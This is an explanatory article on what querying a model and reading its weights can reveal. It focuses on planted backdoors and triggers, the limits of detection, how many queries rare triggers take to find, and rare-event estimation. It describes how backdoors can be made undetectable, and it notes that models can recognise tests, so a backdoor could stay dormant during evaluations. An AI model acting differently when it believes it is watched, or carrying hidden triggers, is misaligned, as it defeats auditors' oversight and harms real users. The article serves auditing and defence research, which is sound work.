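# What querying a neural network and reading its weights can and cannot reveal

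## Querying a model and reading its weights

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units called artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed non-linear rule to the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the pattern of connections. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them using many examples until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

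Training a neural network produces a list of numbers $\theta$, its weights (biases usually count as weights too). Together with the architecture, the weights determine a function $f_\theta$ that assigns an output to every possible input. For example, suppose a single neuron outputs "approve" whenever $2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} - 40 \geq 0$, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. Its weights are 2, −3 and −40, and anyone who knows them can work out the decision for every applicant. A large language model has billions of weights, and it is much harder to read the rule off them. In principle, though, they also determine the model's output for every input, or the probability of each output if the model picks its words at random.

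### Kinds of access

There are two basic ways to find out what a trained network does. Input probing, also called query access or black-box access, means only choosing inputs and observing outputs. Weight reading, or white-box access, means examining the architecture and parameter values, with or without running the network.

Some forms of access fall between querying a model and reading its weights, such as seeing its activations or gradients. Activations are the values that the inner neurons take while the network processes an input. Gradients measure how much the output would change if each input or weight changed slightly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for limited access to internals such as activations or output probabilities, and "white-box" for full access to weights, activations and gradients, plus the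 freedom to train the model further. It also describes a "de facto white-box" arrangement, in which an auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the same distinctions.

Gradients are an example of information that a tester can get from queries alone, but with far less computation from the weights. If the outputs are numerical scores, a tester limited to queries can estimate a gradient by slightly changing each input coordinate in turn. For a picture made of 150,000 numbers, that takes about 150,000 queries. A tester with the weights can compute the whole gradient with one backward pass through the network, using only a few times the computation of a single run.

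*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators of the most capable AI systems mostly had the same access as the public, apart from a few pilots with deeper access, and rarely if ever received model internals. So it matters in practice how much more they would learn from having the weights.

### What each approach misses

*Learning Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices* (Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber, 2024) calls the two approaches "functionalist" and "mechanistic". It studies encoders, which are neural networks that compress another network into a short vector. The networks being encoded are recurrent, meaning they process a sequence step by step and carry a memory from one step to the next. A functionalist encoder sends probing inputs to the network and builds the vector from the network's outputs, while a mechanistic encoder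 builds it from the network's weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction under the names "model-free" and "model-based".

The functionalist approach cannot distinguish between two networks that give the same output on every input, even if one looks answers up in a stored table and the other calculates them. Asking more questions, or choosing each one more cleverly, doesn't help. The difference can still matter, because the two networks may well behave differently if someone later trains them further.

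A mechanistic encoder takes a network's weights as input and must infer what they do. Reordering the neurons within a layer changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes, so an encoder that reads the weights as one long list has to learn that many different lists represent the same function. One remedy is to keep only summary statistics of each weight matrix (mean, standard deviation, a few quantiles), which reordering does not affect. But two networks with identical statistics can behave differently, and the encoder cannot distinguish them. Herrmann and colleagues also adapted a design that ignores only these reorderings and can, in theory, approximate any reasonably well-behaved function of the weights.

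The researchers trained thousands of recurrent networks on hundreds of related tasks, some with formal languages and some with handwritten digits presented piece by piece. The functionalist encoders did clearly better on the hardest test, which was to predict exactly which task a network had learned, even though the mechanistic encoders had more information and, in theory, the advantage. This is presumably because outputs already come in a form that bears on the question.

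Anyone who holds a network's weights can run it, so a weight reader can perform any query-based test on a private copy. For this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* treats the access levels as cumulative, with white-box access including black-box access. A weight reader who does worse than someone limited to queries has made poor use of the weights, since the same queries were available to both.

The limits of reading weights are mostly limits of computation. For example, a loan classifier's weights completely determine whether any possible application would lead it to approve a borrower with no realistic chance of repaying. But if an application takes up 300 bits, there are $2^{300}$ possible applications, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, which is too many to run. Finding the answer from the weights therefore requires an efficient method that avoids trying every application, and cryptography provides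 cases where, under standard assumptions, no such method exists. Other limits are not computational, because weights don't record everything about their history, such as who produced them and why, and this matters for backdoors.

### Backdoors, triggers and keys

A backdoor is a planted change that makes a model behave differently on certain inputs and normally on all others. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard illustration. A bank wants a classifier that decides whether to grant a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It lacks the expertise to train one, so it hires an outside company called Snoogle. The bank tests the finished classifier on past applications it had withheld from Snoogle, and finds it as accurate as promised.

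But Snoogle has built in a mechanism that responds to tiny changes in an application. The classifier would reject a certain customer at \$20,000 but might approve the same customer at \$20,013.57. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which digits to change. The altered application is the trigger, the input (or feature of an input) that activates the backdoor. The backdoor key is the secret information Snoogle uses to compute the right digits for each customer.

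The formal version has two algorithms. The first, Backdoor, replaces the normal training procedure and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a key $bk$. The classifier's decision is either $+1$ or $-1$. The second, Activate, takes an input $x$ and the key and returns an input $x'$ within a small distance $\gamma$ of $x$ that gets the opposite decision, so $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. In the strongest cases this works for every $x$, so every customer's application has a nearby version that flips the decision. Simpler backdoors respond to one fixed phrase or one sticker in a photograph, and the trigger is the only secret.

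*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler definition with a single trigger $x^*$. The attacker replaces a function $f$ with a function $f^*$ such that $f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$, but the two disagree on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs that normally occur. The bank's accuracy check fails because it estimates an average over a probe distribution, here the distribution of ordinary applications, and inputs that almost never occur in that distribution contribute almost nothing to the average.

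Classifiers with no planted backdoor also misclassify some inputs after a small change. These changed inputs are called adversarial examples. Anyone with enough skill can look for them, whereas a backdoor with a key is designed so that only the key's holder can exploit it.

### Detection as telling two distributions apart

It is tempting to treat "does this classifier have a backdoor?" as a question about one object. The theory instead compares two ways of producing classifiers. Training involves chance, at the very least in the random starting weights, so honest training yields a probability distribution over models and backdoored training yields another. A tester receives one model from one of these distributions and answers "backdoored" or "honest". The tester's advantage is

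$$\left|\Pr[\text{answers "backdoored"} \mid \text{backdoored model}] - \Pr[\text{answers "backdoored"} \mid \text{honest model}]\right|.$$

Suppose training can end in only three sets of weights, A, B and C. Honest training produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and backdoored training with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A tester does best by answering "backdoored" on C and "honest" otherwise. This strategy flags 30% of backdoored models and 20% of honest ones, an advantage of 0.1. If the two kinds of model are equally likely, the tester is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

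The best possible advantage always equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Here, it is $\tfrac12(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1$. We can use this distance to define three strengths of indistinguishability.

Under the strongest standard, the two distributions are identical, so no tester can do better than guessing. Some classical constructions in cryptography meet this standard.

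Backdoored and honestly trained networks are statistically indistinguishable when the distance between their distributions is tiny. No test can then tell them apart noticeably better than guessing, even with unlimited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that such backdoors exist for a certain class of deep networks. When reading weights fails, the cause is usually a lack of computation, but here the weights contain almost no information about whether anyone planted a backdoor. Someone with unlimited time could still find a working key by trying all of them. But honestly trained networks of the same class almost always contain such keys too, so finding one is almost no evidence that a backdoor was planted.

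Computational indistinguishability restricts only testers who run in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size $n$. Their advantage must be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. The distributions may still be far apart. For example, a good pseudorandom generator stretches 128 random bits into 256 bits that look random. Its outputs make up at most a $2^{-128}$ share of all 256-bit strings, so a tester who could list them would almost never be wrong, but nobody can list $2^{128}$ strings. Such guarantees rest on unproved assumptions, typically that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard.

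A statistical guarantee is not stronger in every respect, though. The one that Bogdanov and colleagues prove covers every possible tester but allows a larger margin. The distance they obtain shrinks only roughly like $\sqrt{m/n}$, where the network's first layer compresses $n$ numbers into $m$, and they give an efficient test with an advantage of about that size, which a cryptographer would not call negligible.

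Anyone who claims that a backdoor is undetectable must also specify what the tester receives. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor white-box undetectable if efficient testers can't detect it even with a complete description of the model, and black-box undetectable if they can't detect it when they can only send queries. A black-box undetectable backdoor might be obvious to someone who inspects the weights. Undetectability is also always relative to a stated honest training procedure. A bank that doesn't know how an honest version of its classifier would have been trained has nothing to compare the delivered one with.

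### Four different tasks

People use "detecting a backdoor" loosely for several jobs, which differ a great deal in difficulty:

- saying that a model is backdoored, given the model and no particular input;
- finding a triggering input;
- flagging a trigger when it arrives, given the model and the suspicious input;
- removing the backdoor, or at least its effect.

A statistical oddity in a model's weights can suggest that it has a backdoor without giving any hint of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes two main families of detectors. Weight analysis looks for such oddities without running the model on any input. It is fast and did best on small models for which the testers had reference models to compare. Trigger inversion works backwards from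 the model to an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. Finding a triggering input does not quite prove that someone planted a backdoor, because the programme also found "natural" trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts that models learn from their training data with no attacker involved.

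A defender may be able to flag a trigger when it arrives, even when they can't judge the model in isolation, because the input provides extra evidence. Christiano and colleagues study this task because undetectable backdoors rule out a general method for judging the model alone. The defender has to check every input, which for the bank means checking each application as it comes in.

Removing a backdoor does not require detecting it first. Or Zamir, one of the researchers behind the loan example, compared such removal to hand sanitizer in Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*: it works whether or not the hands were dirty. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, the procedure picks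 a random number $u$, has the program compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then has it add the two results. Each of the three inputs is more or less random, so each answer is wrong about 15% of the time, and all three are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with fresh values of $u$ and taking the most common final answer brings the error rate towards zero. If an attacker had corrupted the program's answer for one particular pair $(x, y)$, the procedure would almost never query that pair.

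This needs only queries, so a user with no access to the weights could do it, but the task must have enough structure that the answer to one question follows from the answers to random others. The paper proves results for tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a family of simple yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. A loan policy that consists of a few yes-or-no questions might qualify, while open-ended conversation has no known structure of this kind. For models in general, Reese and colleagues call complete removal without damaging normal performance an unsolved problem, because existing methods reduce the threat but the defender cannot be sure that the model is clean afterwards.

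## A rare trigger and the number of queries needed to find it

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction $p$ of the inputs in a probe distribution and behaves normally on the rest. A tester draws $N$ inputs independently from that distribution and recognises misbehaviour whenever it occurs. Each test has a chance of $1-p$ of missing, so the chance that all $N$ tests miss is

$$(1-p)^N \le e^{-pN}.$$

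If each query has probability $p$ of hitting the trigger, $\ln(1/\eta)/p$ queries are enough to reduce the chance of missing it to $\eta$. For $p = 0.001$, Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that the first hit comes after 1,000 queries on average, and that 2,996 queries give a 95% chance of at least one hit and 4,606 give a 99% chance.

A tester can use the same formula to bound the trigger rate $p$ after $N$ clean tests. Setting $(1-p)^N = 0.05$ gives $p \approx 3/N$, because $\ln 20 \approx 3$. If the true rate were above $3/N$, the chance of a clean run would be less than 5%. So a bank that tries 30,000 ordinary loan applications and sees nothing odd can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 such applications set off a backdoor. Even within that bound, the classifier could make up to 1,000 bad decisions in 10 million applications.

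Measuring a rare rate takes far more runs than seeing one example. With $N$ runs and a true rate $p$, the relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so an error of 10% requires about 100 hits. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, this means about 10 million runs, the figure that *SCARCE* (2026) gives for plain sampling.

OpenAI has run into these limits in practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test a new model by replaying recent conversations and having it write the next reply. After the release of GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 samples of real traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. By the $3/N$ rule, that result would exclude rates above about 4 in a million. They claimed only to exclude rates above 29 in a million, because they assumed the audit might miss anything appearing fewer than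 ten times and allowed for up to ten unknown kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the replay method's floor at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a simulation of 1 million.

### A three-token trigger

A planted trigger can be much rarer than that. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $100{,}000^3 = 10^{15}$ three-token sequences. Suppose exactly one of them activates a backdoor when it is the whole prompt. A tester who tries random sequences needs about $3 \times 10^{15}$ queries for a 95% chance of finding it. Never repeating a sequence cuts this to $0.95 \times 10^{15}$, which takes about 30 years at a million queries per second. A million random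 tests that activate no backdoor would be compatible with as many as three billion working triggers.

If the backdoor responds to the sequence anywhere in a prompt, the tester can use fewer queries by sending long prompts. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token sequences, so about $3 \times 10^{12}$ prompts would be enough. But the model still has to process about $3 \times 10^{15}$ tokens, and adding a fourth token to the trigger multiplies both numbers by 100,000.

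Choosing each query in light of earlier replies doesn't help if the attacker picked the trigger at random. Until the tester hits the trigger, the model replies as a clean model would, so the replies don't indicate where to look next. Srivastava proves a version of this for random sets of triggers. If each input belongs to the set with probability $\varepsilon$, then $m$ queries find a trigger with probability at most $m\varepsilon$, whatever the strategy.

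Attackers often have reasons to pick a less random trigger, such as a phrase that will come up naturally in a victim's work. A tester with a good list of likely triggers might then need only thousands of queries. The $10^{15}$ figure applies to a tester who has no such list. (The later section on poisoned LoRA adapters describes an experiment in which researchers tried prompts on models with a planted trigger.)

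### Inputs outside the probe distribution

The $3/N$ bound applies to the rate of misbehaviour within the probe distribution. If that distribution never includes the trigger, then $p = 0$ and a backdoored model passes all $N$ tests with probability $(1-0)^N = 1$, however large $N$ is.

The bound carries over to deployment if the tester knows how far the two distributions can differ. If no input is more than $r$ times as common in deployment as in testing, the rate of misbehaviour in deployment is at most $rp$, and $N$ clean tests support a bound of about $3r/N$. A trigger that occurs in deployment but never in testing makes $r$ infinite, so the tests give no bound.

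Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include hardly any snow, and whose buyer lives in a snowy region. Consider two cars that drive identically on clear roads, one of which is dangerous in snow. Someone who has seen only clear-road tests must give both cars the same risk estimate, and for at least one of them this estimate is off by at least half the difference between their true risks. Srivastava's theorem also covers the case where a few tests do include snow. If snow makes up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $m$ random test drives and at least a fraction $\delta$ of later drives, the expected error for one of the two cars is at least

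$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m,$$

where $L$ is the extra average loss in snow. For an owner who always drives in snow, after 1,000 test drives of which about 1 in 10,000 involve snow, this comes to about $0.23L$.

Replaying real conversations narrows the gap between testing and deployment but doesn't close it. Williams and colleagues left out conversations with file attachments, for example, so their clean audit sets no limit on how often a trigger that appears only in attached files could occur. Even with the right prompts, a simulation can mislead if its environment differs too much from the real one, as apparently happened with GPT-5.4. The model sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2.

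A more worrying gap is that models can often recognise a test. When the same researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations and 5.4% of those from real traffic. A backdoor that stayed inactive whenever the input looked like a test would almost never show up in conventional evaluations but would be active for most real users.

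### Identifying a function from a known list

So far the tester has known nothing about what the model might be. Herrmann and colleagues analyse a much more favourable situation, in which the tester, called the interrogator, has a complete list $D$ of possible functions. No two of these functions agree on every input, and the interrogator must work out which one is in a black box.

$|D|-1$ queries are always enough. Any two functions that are still possible differ on some input, so querying that input rules out at least one of them. After at most $|D|-1$ such queries, only one function is left. The same number is enough for an interrogator that has to fix all the queries in advance. It can plan a tree of two-way questions that splits $D$ until each function is separated from the others. This tree has $|D|$ end points and therefore $|D|-1$ questions, and the interrogator asks all of them.

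For some lists, adaptive querying needs exponentially fewer queries than fixed querying. Herrmann and colleagues prove this with a family of artificial languages. Each string consists of a block of the letter $a_1$, then a block of $a_2$, and so on up to $a_k$. If the first block has length $n$, the others have lengths $n+m_2, \ldots, n+m_k$. The numbers $m_2, \ldots, m_k$, each between 1 and $M$, define the language. The black box takes the beginning of a string and returns the letters that may come next, or nothing if no string in the language begins that way.

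An adaptive interrogator starts with $a_1a_2$, which fixes $n = 1$, and keeps adding whichever letter the box returns. After about $M(k-1)$ queries, it has a complete string and can identify the language from it. An interrogator that fixes its queries in advance has to cover every possible combination of earlier block lengths, because a wrong guess about an early block makes the rest of the query useless. This takes on the order of $M^{k-1}$ queries. For $M = 10$ and $k = 6$, the adaptive interrogator needs roughly 50 queries and the fixed one roughly 100,000.

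In the worst case, though, being able to adapt gains nothing. Take the functions $f_1, \ldots, f_L$ on the positive whole numbers, defined by

$$f_i(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = i,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Any two of the functions differ only at their two special points. If the interrogator queries $j$, the answer is 0 when the hidden function is $f_j$ and $j$ when it is any other function, so each unsuccessful query rules out exactly one function. In the worst case, $L-2$ queries leave two candidates and one more query distinguishes them, for a total of $L-1$. An adaptive interrogator could write its whole list of queries beforehand, since it already knows what every answer before the first success will be.

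These functions are simple versions of backdoored models. Suppose a list contains $10^{15}$ models, each with a different three-token trigger, and one clean model. Identifying which of them is being queried can take $10^{15}$ queries, even if the interrogator knows everything about the backdoor except the trigger. Each query that misses the trigger rules out only one model and doesn't help in choosing the next query, as the answers in the language example did.

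### Probes learned from a collection of models

Real testers don't have a complete list of possible functions, but they may have a collection of trained models that resemble the one they want to examine. Weight-space learning, a field that treats trained networks as data, uses such collections to learn which queries to send. The usual set-up has $k$ inputs $p_1, \ldots, p_k$, called probes, and a classifier $C$ that sees only the outputs. Its prediction about a model $f$ is

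$$\hat y = C\big(f(p_1), f(p_2), \ldots, f(p_k)\big).$$

The label $y$ might be $f$'s training task or its accuracy. The probes start out random. Training then adjusts both the classifier and the probes to reduce the errors in $\hat y$ over the collection, which requires computing gradients backwards through each model to its inputs. An input on which all the models agree doesn't help tell them apart, so training pushes the probes towards inputs on which the models differ.

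Herrmann and colleagues compared two such encoders. A fixed probing encoder sends the same learned sequences to every network, while an interactive one computes each new probe from the earlier outputs. They tested both on their collections of formal-language and handwritten-digit networks. The 216 languages are four-letter versions of those in the proof, and each digit network received digits all rotated by one angle, which varied between networks. The encoder had to compress each network into 16 numbers that another network, the emulator, could use to imitate it.

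On languages that the encoders had not seen in training, the average imitation loss was 0.015 with interactive probes, 0.023 with fixed probes, and 0.043 to 0.051 for encoders that read the weights. The uncertainty ranges of the two probing results overlap, but only the interactive encoder let the emulator imitate the original networks effectively. The probes it learned were strings from the language of the network it was examining, which is essentially the strategy in the proof. On the digit collection, both kinds of probe reached 0.017, and the best encoders that read the weights reached 0.024.

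Interactive probes were harder to train, and some training runs failed. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and trained directly to predict a digit network's rotation angle, fixed probes did better. A weight reader unaffected by the order of the neurons most consistently predicted other properties, such as training progress.

Good probes are surprisingly hard to learn. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) found in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* that existing learned probes were no better than random ones. In one test, each small network stored a single picture of a piece of clothing, and the task was to name the type of clothing. Accuracy was 80.8% with 128 learned probes and 85.6% with 128 random ones. The learned probes had apparently adapted too closely to the training networks.

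Their remedy, ProbeGen, produces all the probes from one shared generator, $p_i = G(z_i)$, where each probe has its own learned code $z_i$. The generator has only linear layers, which limits how complex the probes can be. This raised accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 72.7% for a method that treats the network's neurons and weights as a graph and 74.5% for the same method with 128 probes added. Once trained, the probes can be used through an ordinary query interface. But the inputs and outputs must mean the same thing in every model, and learning the probes takes about as much compute as training one of the models.

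Learned probes could presumably find backdoors if the collection contained many models with similar triggers, but there is little reason to expect them to find an unfamiliar three-token trigger. Training doesn't steer the probes towards an input that no model in the collection treats specially. Even if one model does treat it specially, its outputs on all other inputs are normal, so the gradient doesn't point towards the trigger.

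### Extrapolating when the behaviour is graded

The counting bound assumes that every clean test is equally uninformative, so it overestimates the number of prompts needed for many behaviours. Suppose each correct token in the right position slightly raised the model's probability of misbehaving. The tester could try all 100,000 choices for the first token, keep the one that raised the probability most, and then do the same for the second and third. If the tester could measure the probabilities precisely enough, the search would take 300,000 prompts instead of $10^{15}$.

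Harmful behaviour in language models is often graded in a similar way. These models usually pick their words at random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one try may still get a harmful answer one time in a million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for a modest number of prompts and use the results to predict the largest value among many more.

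The prediction relies on a regularity in the largest elicitation probabilities. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$, $-\ln Q(n)$ tends to fall as a power of $n$. The researchers fit this trend to the ten largest values in the test set. Suppose $-\ln Q(n)$ halves with every tenfold increase in $n$, starting from 16 at $n = 100$. Then $Q(100)$ is about 1 in 9 million, $Q(1{,}000)$ is about 1 in 3,000, and $Q(100{,}000)$ is about 1 in 7. A test with 100 prompts would almost certainly not elicit the behavior, but the trend in the probabilities would show that the risk grows as more prompts are used.

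In experiments with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, forecasts extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Most of these experiments used the probabilities that the model assigned to specific outputs, which ordinary query access doesn't provide. A smaller experiment that estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling also worked fairly well, correctly predicting in 75% of cases when the largest elicitation probability would exceed one half. The longest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, and the prompts always came from the same distribution as the test set.

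Newer methods steer sampling towards failures instead of extrapolating. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only queries. It scores each reply for severity, keeps the prompts with the most severe replies, generates variations whose replies are at least as severe, and repeats. If each round keeps the worst tenth, a severity reached after five rounds has a probability of about $10^{-5}$. With as few as 200 queries, the method could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long replies. The prompts come from an artificial distribution, so these are not estimates of real-world rates.

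Importance sampling draws from a distribution where failures are common and then corrects for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to make it less safe, samples harmful replies from the altered version, and reweights them to match the original. This can estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 plain samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples from the unaltered model but concentrates on half-written replies whose internal activations suggest that a failure is coming. Both methods need access to the model's internals.

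These methods all depend on near misses that look different from ordinary inputs, and a trigger that requires an exact match has none. A model with such a trigger has the same elicitation probability as a clean model on every other prompt, so until the tester hits the trigger, the data and the forecasts are identical for both models. The severity method fails for the same reason, because keeping the worst tenth does not bring the search closer to the trigger. Importance sampling fails if its new distribution misses the trigger. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) states that an estimate is unbiased only if every input that can fail has some chance of being drawn. In practice, if that chance is tiny, the tester still needs too many queries to find the trigger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling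 over inputs often finds no triggering input and returns an estimate of zero.

A backdoor trained from examples may respond weakly to phrases that resemble its trigger, and these methods could use those responses to find the trigger. An attacker can try to remove the weak responses by also training the model to behave normally on similar phrases. Triggers protected by digital signatures, which a later section covers, are designed so that a near miss reveals nothing useful.

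## Many sets of weights for one function

Anyone who has the weights of a model with a three-token trigger could, in principle, work out which of the $10^{15}$ possible sequences activates it. In practice this is hard, even if nobody has tried to hide the trigger, partly because an enormous number of different sets of weights compute the same function. A change of weights that leaves the function unchanged is called a reparametrization, and two networks with different weights but the same output on every input are functionally equivalent.

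### A network with two neurons

Much of the theory concerns neurons that apply the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with one input and two such neurons:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x+1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4).$$

At $x = 5$ the neurons produce 11 and 1, so the output is $33 - 2 = 31$.

Swapping the two neurons changes the incoming weights from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$, the biases from $(1, -4)$ to $(-4, 1)$ and the outgoing weights from $(3, -2)$ to $(-2, 3)$. Every number in the list has moved, but the output is still 31, because the network adds the same two terms in a different order.

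Next, multiply the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by $c = 10$ and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

$$f(x) = 0.3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(20x+10) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-4).$$

At $x = 5$ the first term is $0.3 \times 110 = 33$, as before. This works for every input and every positive $c$, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$.

A layer of 512 neurons has $512! \approx 3.5 \times 10^{1166}$ orderings, and a network with two such layers has about $10^{2333}$. Rescaling adds a continuous choice of $c$ for each neuron.

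Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have a further freedom. An attention head is a component that lets one position in a text draw on information from others. It scores a pair of positions, represented by row vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$, as $x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are its query and key matrices. Only the product $W_Q W_K^\top$ affects the score, and for any invertible matrix $M$,

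$$(W_Q M)(M^{-1} W_K^\top) = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

The value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies, also affect the network's function only through their product. In a head of dimension 128, each $M$ has 16,384 entries to choose. Many models rotate the query and key vectors to mark positions in the text, which restricts the choice of $M$ for the query and key matrices but not for the value and output matrices.

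### How weight readers deal with this

A classifier that reads a network's weights as one long list loses no information, but it has to learn from examples which sets of weights compute the same function. Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, tested this on 500 small image classifiers, each trained on 25 of 50 categories. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the weights which categories each network had learned. Its accuracy was 50.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 84.4% when they repeated the experiment with 500 networks that all started from the same briefly trained weights.

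Networks that share a starting point presumably keep their neurons in roughly the same order and at roughly the same scale, so a given position in the list means the same thing in each of them. When the researchers added two more families of the same size, from other starting points, to the training data, accuracy on the original family fell from 84.4% to 68.6%.

Layer statistics avoid the ordering problem but discard information about which weight connects to which. Swapping only the outgoing weights 3 and −2 in the two-neuron network leaves every layer's statistics unchanged but lowers the output at $x = 5$ from 31 to −19. Rescaling a neuron changes the statistics but not the function. Horwitz and colleagues also built a benchmark of large image classifiers, each fine-tuned on 50 of 100 categories. A classifier working from layer statistics was right about 50% to 63% of the categories,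 compared with 50% for guessing.

Permutation-equivariant networks have the reordering symmetry built in. Reordering the neurons of the network being read reorders the reader's internal values in the same way and changes nothing else. Pooling those values at the end then gives an answer that doesn't depend on the order. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues worked out every linear layer with this equivariance in *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023), and showed that these layers need only three operations: pooling values over neurons, copying a value to many positions, and ordinary fully connected layers. Zhou and colleagues developed an equivalent layer in *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) and extended the approach to convolutional networks, a common design for images. Both kinds of reader still treat two rescaled copies of a network as different,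 and Navon and colleagues left scaling for later work.

Kofinas et al. and Lim et al. get the same symmetry another way, using graph networks that represent neurons as nodes and weights as links between them. A graph has no built-in order, so reordering the neurons in a layer makes no difference.

In theory, these readers lose hardly anything important by ignoring order. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, proved that the designs of Navon, Zhou, Kofinas, Lim and their colleagues can all approximate the same things, though one attention-based variant needs an extra condition. If a property depends only on the network's function, as accuracy does, and varies continuously with it, these readers can approximate it as closely as desired over any bounded set of weights. The same holds for properties that depend on the particular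 weights, such as their overall size, as long as no two neurons in a hidden layer have exactly the same bias, which is almost always true in practice. The theorem doesn't limit how large the reader may have to be, or guarantee that training will find it.

*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) extends the graph approach to rescaling. *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025) explains that a natural way to treat scaled copies alike is to divide a vector by its length. In our example, the first neuron's incoming weight and bias are $(2, 1)$ in one version and $(20, 10)$ in the other, and both become about $(0.89, 0.45)$. Division alone would discard too much, because multiplying the incoming weight and bias by 10 without adjusting the outgoing weight changes the function. The network reading the weights also needs a quantity such as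 the outgoing weight times the length of the incoming vector, which is about 6.7 in both versions. If its final output is the same for all scaled copies, that output can't depend on how a neuron's strength is split between incoming and outgoing weights. The split doesn't affect the function, but it does affect how the network responds to further training.

These readers are hard to use on large models. Horwitz and colleagues tried the graph network of Kofinas and colleagues on single layers of a vision transformer and got near-random results. Their own method, ProbeX, multiplies one weight matrix $X$ inside the model by learned vectors $u$ and reads the responses $Xu$. This resembles input probing, but it requires the weights, because you can't feed an arbitrary vector to an inner layer through an ordinary query. On the benchmark of large image classifiers, ProbeX reached 71% to 89% accuracy.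 A linear classifier on the flattened weights of a layer reached 61% to 71% and needed at least 25 times as many parameters.

ProbeX achieves this largely by avoiding the symmetry problem. It doesn't treat a layer with shuffled neurons as equivalent to the original, so it relies on all the models having been fine-tuned from a common ancestor and needs a new reader for each family. A small number of readers could still cover many models, because half of the about 250,000 models that the researchers examined on the model-sharing site Hugging Face belonged to 20 families.

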